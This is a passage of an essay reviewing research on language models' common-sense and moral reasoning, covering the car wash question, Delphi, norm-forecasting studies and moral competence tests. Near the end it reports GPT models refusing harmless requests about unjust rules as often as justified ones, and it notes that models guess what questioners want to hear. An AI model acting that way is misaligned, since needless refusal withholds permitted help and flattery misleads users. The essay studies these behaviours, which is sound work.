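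The pairs also cast doubt on whether prompting can fix the problem. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions that all contained a constraint, but it did not improve the model's selectivity on the pairs. Only one of 12 planned comparisons between prompts showed an improvement. Wu and colleagues had reported that an instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4%. Some of that gain may be real, but they included no feasible tasks to test whether the instruction also led the model to judge those infeasible. Jo's experiments also lacked such tasks.

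Li and colleagues also examined how the distance affects the answer. They used seven models with public weights, so they could calculate the probability of each answer directly. For 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If a model understood that the car must be at the car wash, its preference for driving there should not depend on the distance.

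In every model, the preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve for the car wash as for the coffee shop. The need for the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. Six models therefore recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve also sloped. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, enough to make them negative. On accuracy alone, this model would seem to have understood the question. But it had been right in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, so its success depended on how the researchers asked the question and read off the answer.

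### People make similar mistakes

Defenders of language models point out that people are also bad at setting aside misleading content. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they believe the conclusion, but it is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call such influences content effects. People also find it easier to check whether a rule about underage drinking has been broken than to check a rule of the same form about letters and numbers.

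Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and others found the same effects in language models. The models reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer. People make such mistakes too, so the mistakes alone do not show that a system cannot reason.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a single silly mistake as proof that a model doesn't understand, but it doesn't show that models and people make the mistake for the same reason. A model could pick up a bias towards believable conclusions from text written by people who have that bias. The comparison with people also has to hold for the particular test, and on the pairs from Li and colleagues, most models confused the two versions more often than the human raters did.

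Comparisons with people can also go wrong in the other direction. A 2024 study by Vittoria Dentella and others concluded that language models were worse than people at understanding very simple English statements. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) repeated the human part of that study in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. In one item, written partly in the passive voice, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed Alice, and Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. The question is whether, in this context, Mary was kissed. The expected answer is "no", although a reader might reasonably suppose that someone kissed her back.

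Goldberg and colleagues gave the items to 120 people. Half could look back at the statements when they read the question, and they answered 85% correctly, compared with 73% for those who could not. GPT-4 had scored 81%, the open model Falcon-180B-Chat 76%, and OpenAI's newer o1 got everything right. People and some of the weaker models did worse on verbs such as "kiss" and "hug", where the action is often mutual. Goldberg and colleagues also rechecked the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had marked 25% of them wrongly or too harshly.

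They regard reading without looking back as the more natural test of comprehension. But it puts people at a disadvantage, because a language model can use the whole text while it answers. People who could look back did better than GPT-4 and Falcon but worse than o1. The original study was therefore weak evidence of a deficit in models, and o1 had no such deficit on these items. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), likewise suggests that apparent deficits may come from how researchers design and score their tests.

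### Whether the failures fit the brute force objection

If the brute force objection is right and a model has only surface associations, it should follow the conspicuous cue when that cue conflicts with what the task requires. It should also give the same answer when a small change in wording changes the crucial fact. Making it state the goal first should not help much, since it would have no relevant knowledge to bring out.

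The results fit the first prediction. Short distances led models to recommend walking, and extra numbers led them to calculate, as one would expect of models that interpolate between familiar cases. The car wash question is difficult because it closely resembles thousands of ordinary questions about whether to walk or drive.

The second prediction fails for the models Li and colleagues tested. A small edit usually changed the answer in the right direction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. Across ten models and 100 pairs, there was only one case in which a model typically chose the wrong action in both versions. The two versions differed by a couple of words, so a model that matched only the wording could hardly have done this. Jo's results count against the third prediction too, though they concern a single question.

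The failures therefore support a more modest criticism than the slogan suggests. Models do take the crucial fact into account, but they often weigh it against other considerations when it should settle the matter. However close the car wash is, the car has to be there to be washed. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in these studies date from April 2026, so later ones may handle such facts better. It is also unclear how much people differ from models here, because Li and colleagues didn't vary the distance for their human raters. People in a hurry might also be more likely to answer "walk" at 10 metres than at 3 kilometres.

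## Predicting what people approve of

Whether it is rude to mow the lawn at night depends at least partly on what people think, unlike whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Researchers therefore usually test language models on questions about norms by checking how well they predict people's judgements.

*Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early system for predicting what people approve of. A user typed in a short description of an action, and the system returned a judgement such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". It labelled helping a friend good and helping a friend spread fake news bad. It rated killing a bear as acceptable to save your child, but not to please your child. When given pairs of actions to compare, it ranked stabbing someone *with* a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone *over* a cheeseburger.

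### A moral textbook for a machine

Delphi began as a language model with 11 billion parameters that already had extra training on common-sense questions, including WinoGrande. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, which they compiled from five existing collections. One of these, Social Chemistry, covers 104,000 situations from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Online workers wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5 a.m.

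People made far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because Jiang and colleagues reused many of them. They turned statements into questions, added details of the situation to the action, and varied the grammar. They also reversed rules to give the model false ones to reject. For example, they changed the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings to say that it is rude to do so, and gave the answer "no, it is kind".

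Jiang and colleagues describe this approach as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right or wrong. They preferred it to programming general principles into a model because such principles have too many exceptions. "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions for self-defence and killing mosquitoes, and no short list of rules covers when it is acceptable to interrupt a meeting or ignore a phone call.

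### What the scores compared

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi was 92.1% accurate, while GPT-3 scored 52.3% when given no examples. They concluded that scale alone doesn't give a language model human values, and that a machine needs a detailed textbook of right and wrong.

These two percentages measure different things. For the 92.1%, Delphi wrote its judgements in words, and three online workers decided whether each one was plausible. For the 52.3%, Jiang and colleagues attached a phrase for each category to the description of the action and counted the phrase to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its answer. They then checked only whether these answers correctly separated bad actions from all others. The table shows both measures.

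| | Correct category | Written judgement accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 68.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3 without examples | 52.3% | not measured |
| Always choosing the commonest category | 66.1% | not measured |

Without examples, GPT-3 did worse than a rule that ignores the question, so its score is a poor measure of how much it had learned about morality. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 wrote judgements that people accepted 83.9% of the time, about eight percentage points below Delphi's rate. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model a whole country's manners and mostly show it what kind of answer to give, so most of the knowledge behind those judgements must have come from pretraining.

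Delphi's lead is much larger on categories, but there the right answer was whatever label the Norm Bank contained. For "Expect people to be adventurous when it comes to food", GPT-3 answered "It's good" and Delphi answered "You shouldn't". A sensible person could give either answer. Delphi learned from its training on the Norm Bank which answer the annotators tended to give, which raises its score but doesn't necessarily improve its judgment.

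Delphi still did better than GPT-3 on 2,160 deliberately tricky questions, mostly from users and online workers. People accepted 80.6% of Delphi's written judgements, compared with 75.8% of GPT-3's when it was given examples.

### Averages and verdicts

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi averages people's judgements and presents the result as a moral verdict. Suppose 60% of annotators think it rude to leave a party without saying goodbye and 40% think it fine. A model that gives its most probable answer will reply "it's rude". The reply leaves out the 40% and is worded as a claim about leaving parties, not about what annotators think.

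In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues present Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of American participants and does not prescribe moral truth. They say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, which came mainly from educated, white online workers in the United States.

Jiang and colleagues also compare their method with one that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to collect people's judgements about many particular cases and look for the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct the judgements too, since a whole population can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi carries out only the part that starts from people's judgements.

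One of their own tests shows why that part isn't enough. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups into statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as describing how the world is, so some of the rejections may be accurate descriptions of injustice rather than signs of prejudice.

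To count any of these rejections as errors, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that everyone has all these rights, an assumption they did not get from polling the annotators. They also collected new judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong in a public demonstration, including one about genocide for the greater good, and used them to train an improved version, which rejected 0.7% of the statements about rights. Choosing which answers to correct also requires some view about what counts as a mistake.

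Defenders therefore concede much of what the critics say, including that common opinion can be wrong. The critics also have a good case about presentation. The 2021 paper opens by asking what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically, and a user who reads "it's wrong" receives a moral judgement rather than a survey result. Delphi's output fits Hare's inverted-commas sense of "wrong", which reports what people call wrong without endorsing their view, but the word appeared on screen without the inverted commas.

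### Forecasting American norms

Later researchers asked models for the survey result directly. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

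They then asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and used the mean of its answers. Later they did the same with three newer models. They scored each model by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the human averages, and scored every participant in the same way.

GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average and came closer than all 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each came closer than at least 98% of participants. People could answer only in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference. After rounding, even Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96% of participants.

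But the participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average, and Strimling and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from everyone's average. To see how much this matters, suppose four people rate three scenarios and a forecaster predicts the averages.

| | Eating on a bus | Reading at a family dinner | Whistling in an elevator | Mean distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
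| Ana | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Dev | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Average of the four | 6 | 4 | 3 | |
| Forecaster | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The forecaster beats all four people and doesn't need any opinion about buses to do so, but none of the four has made a mistake. Ana gave her own opinion, which is that eating on a bus is fine. She may know that other people mind it more, and might have answered 6 if asked to predict the average. Her distance from the average measures how unusual her opinions are rather than how little she knows about other people's.

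The published figures suggest that this effect was large. A typical scenario had about 40 ratings, and its average had a standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points.

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average, even if she knew exactly what the average was. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is less than half that.

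Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed, but defend the comparison by arguing that someone who rates how appropriate an act is reports her impression of a shared norm, not just her own taste. This is partly right. A man who loves to sing can still rate singing in an elevator as inappropriate, because he knows how people react to it. But people also disagree about manners, and nobody can tell from a single rating how much of it is perception and how much is opinion.

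*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* removes this difficulty.

In this 2026 follow-up, 320 people estimated the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios, so they and the six models had the same task. The models' estimates were still clearly more accurate than the average person's. Individuals often gave extreme answers, as if almost everyone would find an act either perfectly fine or completely unacceptable.

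People's mistakes differed, however, so combining their estimates helped a lot. If the true average is 5 and three people guess 1, 4 and 9, their mean is 4.67, which is closer than any single guess. The models tended to make the same mistakes as each other. If three models guess 7, 7 and 8, averaging them doesn't help. Combinations of human and model estimates did best.

### Where the American forecasts went wrong

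People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 rated reading as if it meant reading a novel during the sermon. GPT-4.5 also estimated 1.27 for mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00. "Mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, but mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

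Strimling and colleagues suggest that such mistakes show a limit on what statistical learning can achieve without experience of the situations. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high rather than too low. GPT-4.5's worst mistake was rating waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, but the other three models were off by about one point or less. The four models' errors were correlated (0.29 to 0.60), but models trained on similar text could make similar mistakes without having a permanent limit in common.

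Strimling and colleagues also describe the models as learning from text alone, which isn't quite accurate, because all four were commercial systems that had undergone post-training and could process images. Their success shows that a model can predict American manners without a body or a social life, but not how much of that ability came from predicting text and how much from people's feedback.

### Ninety societies

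Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, which combined 15 kinds of behaviour with ten situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, then asked four models to estimate the average ratings in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

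A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which societies are stricter. Suppose three societies give an act average ratings of +1, 0 and −1. Estimates of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 would put the societies in the right order but make them too similar, while estimates of −1, 0 and +1 would have the right amount of variation but swap the strictest and most permissive societies. Eriksson and colleagues checked for the first error by comparing standard deviations across societies, and for the second by correlating the estimates with the survey averages.

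| | Variation, as a share of the surveyed variation | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models were good at ranking scenarios within a society, but poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario. Their ratings also differed between societies less than half as much as people's ratings did. Correcting for noise in the survey changed these results only slightly. Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so the small differences between societies were not simply due to the models avoiding extreme numbers.

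The results varied greatly with the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviour that people tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because writers discuss cultural differences about such behaviour more openly. That would fit Choi's point that people don't write down what they take for granted, since advice for travellers is more likely to mention kissing in public than reading a newspaper. But the study covered only 15 kinds of behaviour, so this explanation is still a guess.

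Asking in the local language helped somewhat. In a test on 16 societies, it removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the added differences didn't consistently match the real ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful comparison because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the differences between them when prompted in either English or Arabic.

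Eriksson and colleagues also left out the name of the society. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the US estimates were second closest. A user who asks how to behave without saying where may therefore get advice that fits the model's estimates of American norms. Those estimates aren't entirely accurate, since the answers were closer to the surveyed norms of at least three other societies than to those of the United States.

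The models had similar trouble with changes over time. For 26 societies, Eriksson and colleagues could compare the new survey with one from 2000 to 2003, and they asked each model to estimate both today's ratings and those of twenty years ago. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65% right, but the other three models got between 46% and 52%.

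The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. Across the 90 societies, the worst model came closer to the society's average than 46% of respondents did, on average, and the best came closer than 82%. Respondents were again giving their own opinions rather than predicting the average, which should have made them easy to beat.

Some of the mismatch may come from the survey. Its samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents were students. But the averages for students and for the full samples were almost identical, and asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its estimates. It is less clear whether the models lack knowledge of these societies or the prompts failed to bring it out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released newer models by the time the study appeared.

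### The claim about scale, five years later

General-purpose models forecast American norms very well without being built for the task. This counts against part of what Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2021, that a machine would need a specially made moral textbook. They still maintain in the journal version that scale and general post-training aren't enough, because GPT-4 matched the Norm Bank's judgements only 79.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Delphi. But GPT-4 was given no examples, and the older and weaker GPT-3 reached 82.8% with some, so part of the gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with the test.

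Delphi's training supports the same conclusion. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi scored 86.9%, and the full set raised this to 93.2%. The underlying model must have contained most of what Delphi needed. A larger underlying model also did better than a smaller one.

These results don't show that scale alone is enough, because every later model in these comparisons had post-training and nobody tested the same models without it. Newer models also weren't always better. GPT-5 made larger errors on American norms than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on cultural differences, although the two ran with different reasoning settings. The 2021 conclusion was also about human values, and a model that can predict what Americans approve of may not hold those values itself.

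### Approval and the norm behind it

The American study is strong evidence that language carries a great deal of information about norms, including ones that people seldom write down as rules. It also shows that models have this information, at least for the United States. A critic can still argue that predicting approval is different from grasping a norm.

An average rating can hide the lack of a shared norm. If half of a group rates an act 0 and the other half rates it 9, the average is 4.5, a rating that nobody gave. A model could predict that average perfectly and still miss how divided people are over the act. Nguyen and colleagues found that many chatbots are also poor at representing how much people disagree about common-sense statements.

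People can also misjudge one another. In an office, nobody might mind if a colleague leaves at five, but everyone might believe that the others mind. If a survey then asks how appropriate it is to leave at five, most employees will give it a low rating. A model that predicts this rating is correct about the survey but may have missed that nobody disapproves. This is a problem for Strimling and colleagues' defence, because if ratings are only people's estimates of a norm, a model that matches the average rating has matched those estimates, including their mistakes.

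Someone who grasps a norm can also usually say what it is for and notice when it doesn't apply. Delphi's makers tested something closer to the second ability by adding details to simple actions in 259 situations. When a detail made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases. This is better evidence of grasping norms than a forecast of averages, because the details often reverse the usual verdict.

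But Delphi labelled running a blender as rude at both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. It did better with lawnmowers, labelling mowing late at night as rude but fine if the neighbours can't hear. Using either machine at night is rude because the noise keeps people awake. The Norm Bank listed running a blender at 5 a.m. as rude, and Delphi may have associated the rudeness with the blender instead of the hour.

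## Judging for the right reasons

Delphi was right that running a blender at 3 a.m. is rude, but apparently for the wrong reason. A system has moral competence if it can identify the considerations that matter in a case, weigh them and base its judgment on them. A system without this ability could still match people's verdicts.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral judgement with arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so some of them would say that 8 ÷ ½ is 4. A system that forecasts people's answers should forecast 4 for those people, and it could do so without working out that the correct answer is 16.

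The comparison shows that accurate forecasts don't prove competence, but a good forecaster may still be competent. A maths teacher can predict that a pupil will answer 4 because she understands division and knows where pupils go wrong. A language model might also predict what people call cruel partly by working out what makes acts cruel. Researchers can't simply mark a model's verdicts right or wrong, because ethics has no agreed answer key. They can examine its reasons, or change the facts of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that existing tests mostly check only whether models match human judgements.

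### The same case in different words

If a verdict rests on the moral considerations in a case, rewording the case without changing those considerations should not change the verdict. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Albrecht and others found that language models could outscore people on collections of ethical questions, yet reverse their verdicts after a simple rewording. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports a similar weakness in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and finds that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter which values a model seemed to hold.

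MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature survey, describes a study of 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. Even the most advanced models gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time when the same dilemma was presented differently.

Reversals in such dilemmas are less damaging than they look. When the reasons on each side are nearly equal, a small change in wording may be enough to change the answer, and people are sensitive to wording too. It is worse if rephrasing a plain case of cruelty changes a model's judgment. Albrecht's result is closer to this second case, since the models also made basic moral errors that people rarely make, but those models were from 2022.

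### A roadmap for better tests

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they thought it necessary because some studies had found that people preferred a model's ethical reasoning to that of other people, or even to a newspaper's ethics column, and researchers had begun to credit models with moral expertise. Haas and colleagues reply that plausible advice doesn't establish expertise. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating donor organs would need evidence that the model responds to the right considerations, because the model will be given cases that no test included.

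A model may answer a moral question correctly by imitation, because it has been trained on most of the well-known test questions and on what people have written about the answers. Models are also good at guessing what a questioner wants to hear. Haas and colleagues therefore propose new questions designed to prevent this. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. Few people have written about such a family, so a model can't just repeat the usual opinion.

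They also recommend asking each question in several wordings and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short answer.

Another difficulty is that many considerations can bear on a case, and a detail that matters in one case may be irrelevant in another. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose building questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. As with altered benchmark questions, the verdict should change only when a relevant detail does.

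Moral standards also vary between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, since they don't think a clever test can solve this problem. The variation complicates their other proposals too. Families differ, for example, on whether a lie to a grandparent is much worse than a lie to a cousin, so somebody has to decide whether "grandparent" is a relevant detail before anyone can score the answers.

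May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The roadmap supports the more cautious conclusion that existing tests can't show whether current systems have it.

### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov and colleagues had already tried to test more than verdicts. They divide moral competence into five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
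- judging how important each feature is
- explaining why it matters morally
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement
- noticing what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 short cases from published collections. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered questions about all five abilities, and so did 22 people who were not philosophers. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability.

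Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into a score, β, for each system. The probability that an assessor prefers system A's answer to system B's is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The human answers are the baseline, with a score of zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

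These cases may have been too easy. The models might have seen them in training, and whoever writes such a case has already left out most of what doesn't matter and has often described the rest in words like "steal" or "lie". Someone who finds an injured stranger in the street has to notice for herself that the injury matters and the colour of his coat doesn't.

The second experiment therefore used 12 cases based on unpublished stories. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They added answers from professional moral philosophers, and 586 new assessors compared the results. The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features as the chance of beating the human answer. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

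| Model | Ready-made cases | Buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how important the features were. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. Gemini did better than people at noticing missing information.

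Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences are small. Even Claude's answer would beat the human one about four times in ten. Kilov and colleagues also compared each model's first attempt with the best of several human answers to each case. Different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments, so some of the models' decline may be due to better human answers in the second.

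The philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five abilities. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps assessors without that training couldn't recognise its benefits. On average, about 73% of assessors sided with the majority on a given comparison. With roughly ten assessors per comparison, the average majority would have been a little over 60% even if they had chosen at random.

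### Giving philosophers and models the same task

MoReBench, a much larger test that Chiu and others released in 2025, also made models look weak. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with criteria that philosophers wrote for judging an analysis of it. A model writes an analysis, and another model checks how many of the criteria the analysis meets. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*) point out that nobody knows what a philosopher would score. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had written a single analysis, which can be sensible without mentioning everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

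| Model | Score for its analysis | Coverage by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models could recognise. But the tiny model in the bottom row covered 81% of what the philosophers wrote, so many of their criteria are probably points that apply to almost any dilemma, such as considering who might be harmed.

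Zhu and Lazar also report that, among the points found in only one group's lists, the models had 2.26 times as many as the philosophers. Most of the surplus concerned balanced presentation, practical steps and admitting uncertainty. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the totals are nearly equal, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

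The philosophers' criteria were often more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of them in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. But broader criteria are easier to meet. With the new criteria, Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4, so the revised test provides little evidence of how well the stronger model reasons.

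Some of the narrowness may also have been worth keeping. Zhu and Lazar object to criteria that require a response both to name a consideration and to explain how it affects the overall reasoning. These criteria do combine two requirements, but explaining how a consideration affects the reasoning is much of what it means to judge for the right reasons.

None of this overturns the result about buried facts, because MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared, like the cases in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, where models also did well. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail in a messier setting where it must identify what matters on its own.

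### Lazar's assessment of the leading models

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, now thinks that the experiment with buried facts was too small. His *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after his group added irrelevant details, placed the case inside a chat transcript or inserted other distractions. The lists from before and after these changes largely agreed. The distractions did badly disrupt a model with only half a billion parameters.

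For leading models, this result should replace the earlier one, at least provisionally. But the test compared a model's lists with and without distractions, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would pass. Lazar himself says the test may not be sensitive enough.

Even if a model finds the relevant facts, irrelevant ones can still affect its verdict, just as a juror who lists all the evidence correctly can be swayed by the defendant's smile. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

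Lazar's overall view is favourable. He thinks leading models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and that they can recognise and understand the reasons that bear on a single written case. He is less sure that their judgements cohere across cases, or that the models act on those judgements. Someone can understand a reason without acting on it, as externalists about moral motivation would expect.

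One of his group's experiments tested whether models' preferences were consistent. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step made an outcome clearly better or worse. A ladder might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. They had models choose between each step and various unrelated outcomes. A model that would rather save ten people than a famous painting should also rather save a hundred. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to the right order, compared with 10% for a base model, which suggests that much of this consistency comes from post-training.

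In another experiment, users asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, where helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests nearly as often as requests they had good reason to refuse. Grok tended to help with both kinds, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training rather than a lack of ability. He may be right, but a model that refuses whether or not the rule is legitimate isn't responding to the reason for having the rule.

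### Elevated language

Fluent moral language may give a misleading impression of how a model decides. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas and classified more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In one dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Someone at the lowest stages might say that he shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison. A typical answer at stage 4 is that society depends on people obeying the law. At stages 5 and 6, people appeal to principles, for example that a life matters more than property.

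About half of human responses are typically at stage 4, and about a fifth are at stages 5 and 6. Among the models' responses, 10% were at stage 4 and 86% at stages 5 and 6. Model size made little difference, since even Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The choice of dilemma also made little difference, with averages ranging from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway tram would kill one person instead of several.

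Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers but not to reason like them. They also argue that a system that treats such different problems alike isn't reasoning about them at all. The second claim goes too far, because a stage describes the kind of reason someone gives, not its content. A philosopher could appeal to the value of life in one dilemma and the importance of honesty in another, and both answers would be at the same high stage.

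The scoring also needs more support. Other language models assigned the stages, and Kasat and colleagues did not check these ratings against human judges. They acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble what developers reward during training, so a high score may show little more than that the training worked.

Kasat and colleagues also found that some models' choices didn't match their reasons. These models justified their choices in the language of stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still fairly closely related.

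The importance of this gap is hard to judge, because stages of moral development describe reasons, and the same action can follow from reasons at different stages. Heinz could refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he believes that nobody may take what others need. A model would fail more clearly if it said that life always outweighs property and then told Heinz not to steal the drug.

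### People's reasons often come afterwards

Defenders of language models can reply that people's stated reasons often come after their verdicts too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict through quick intuition and look for reasons later. In a well-known example, an adult brother and sister secretly sleep together once, using contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk to a child or the emotional damage. When reminded that the story rules these out, they often stand by their verdict and admit they can't explain it. Some psychologists answer that these people don't believe that nobody was harmed, which would make their reasons better than they seem.

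There is some evidence that models also change their reasons to suit the situation. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study of more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given.

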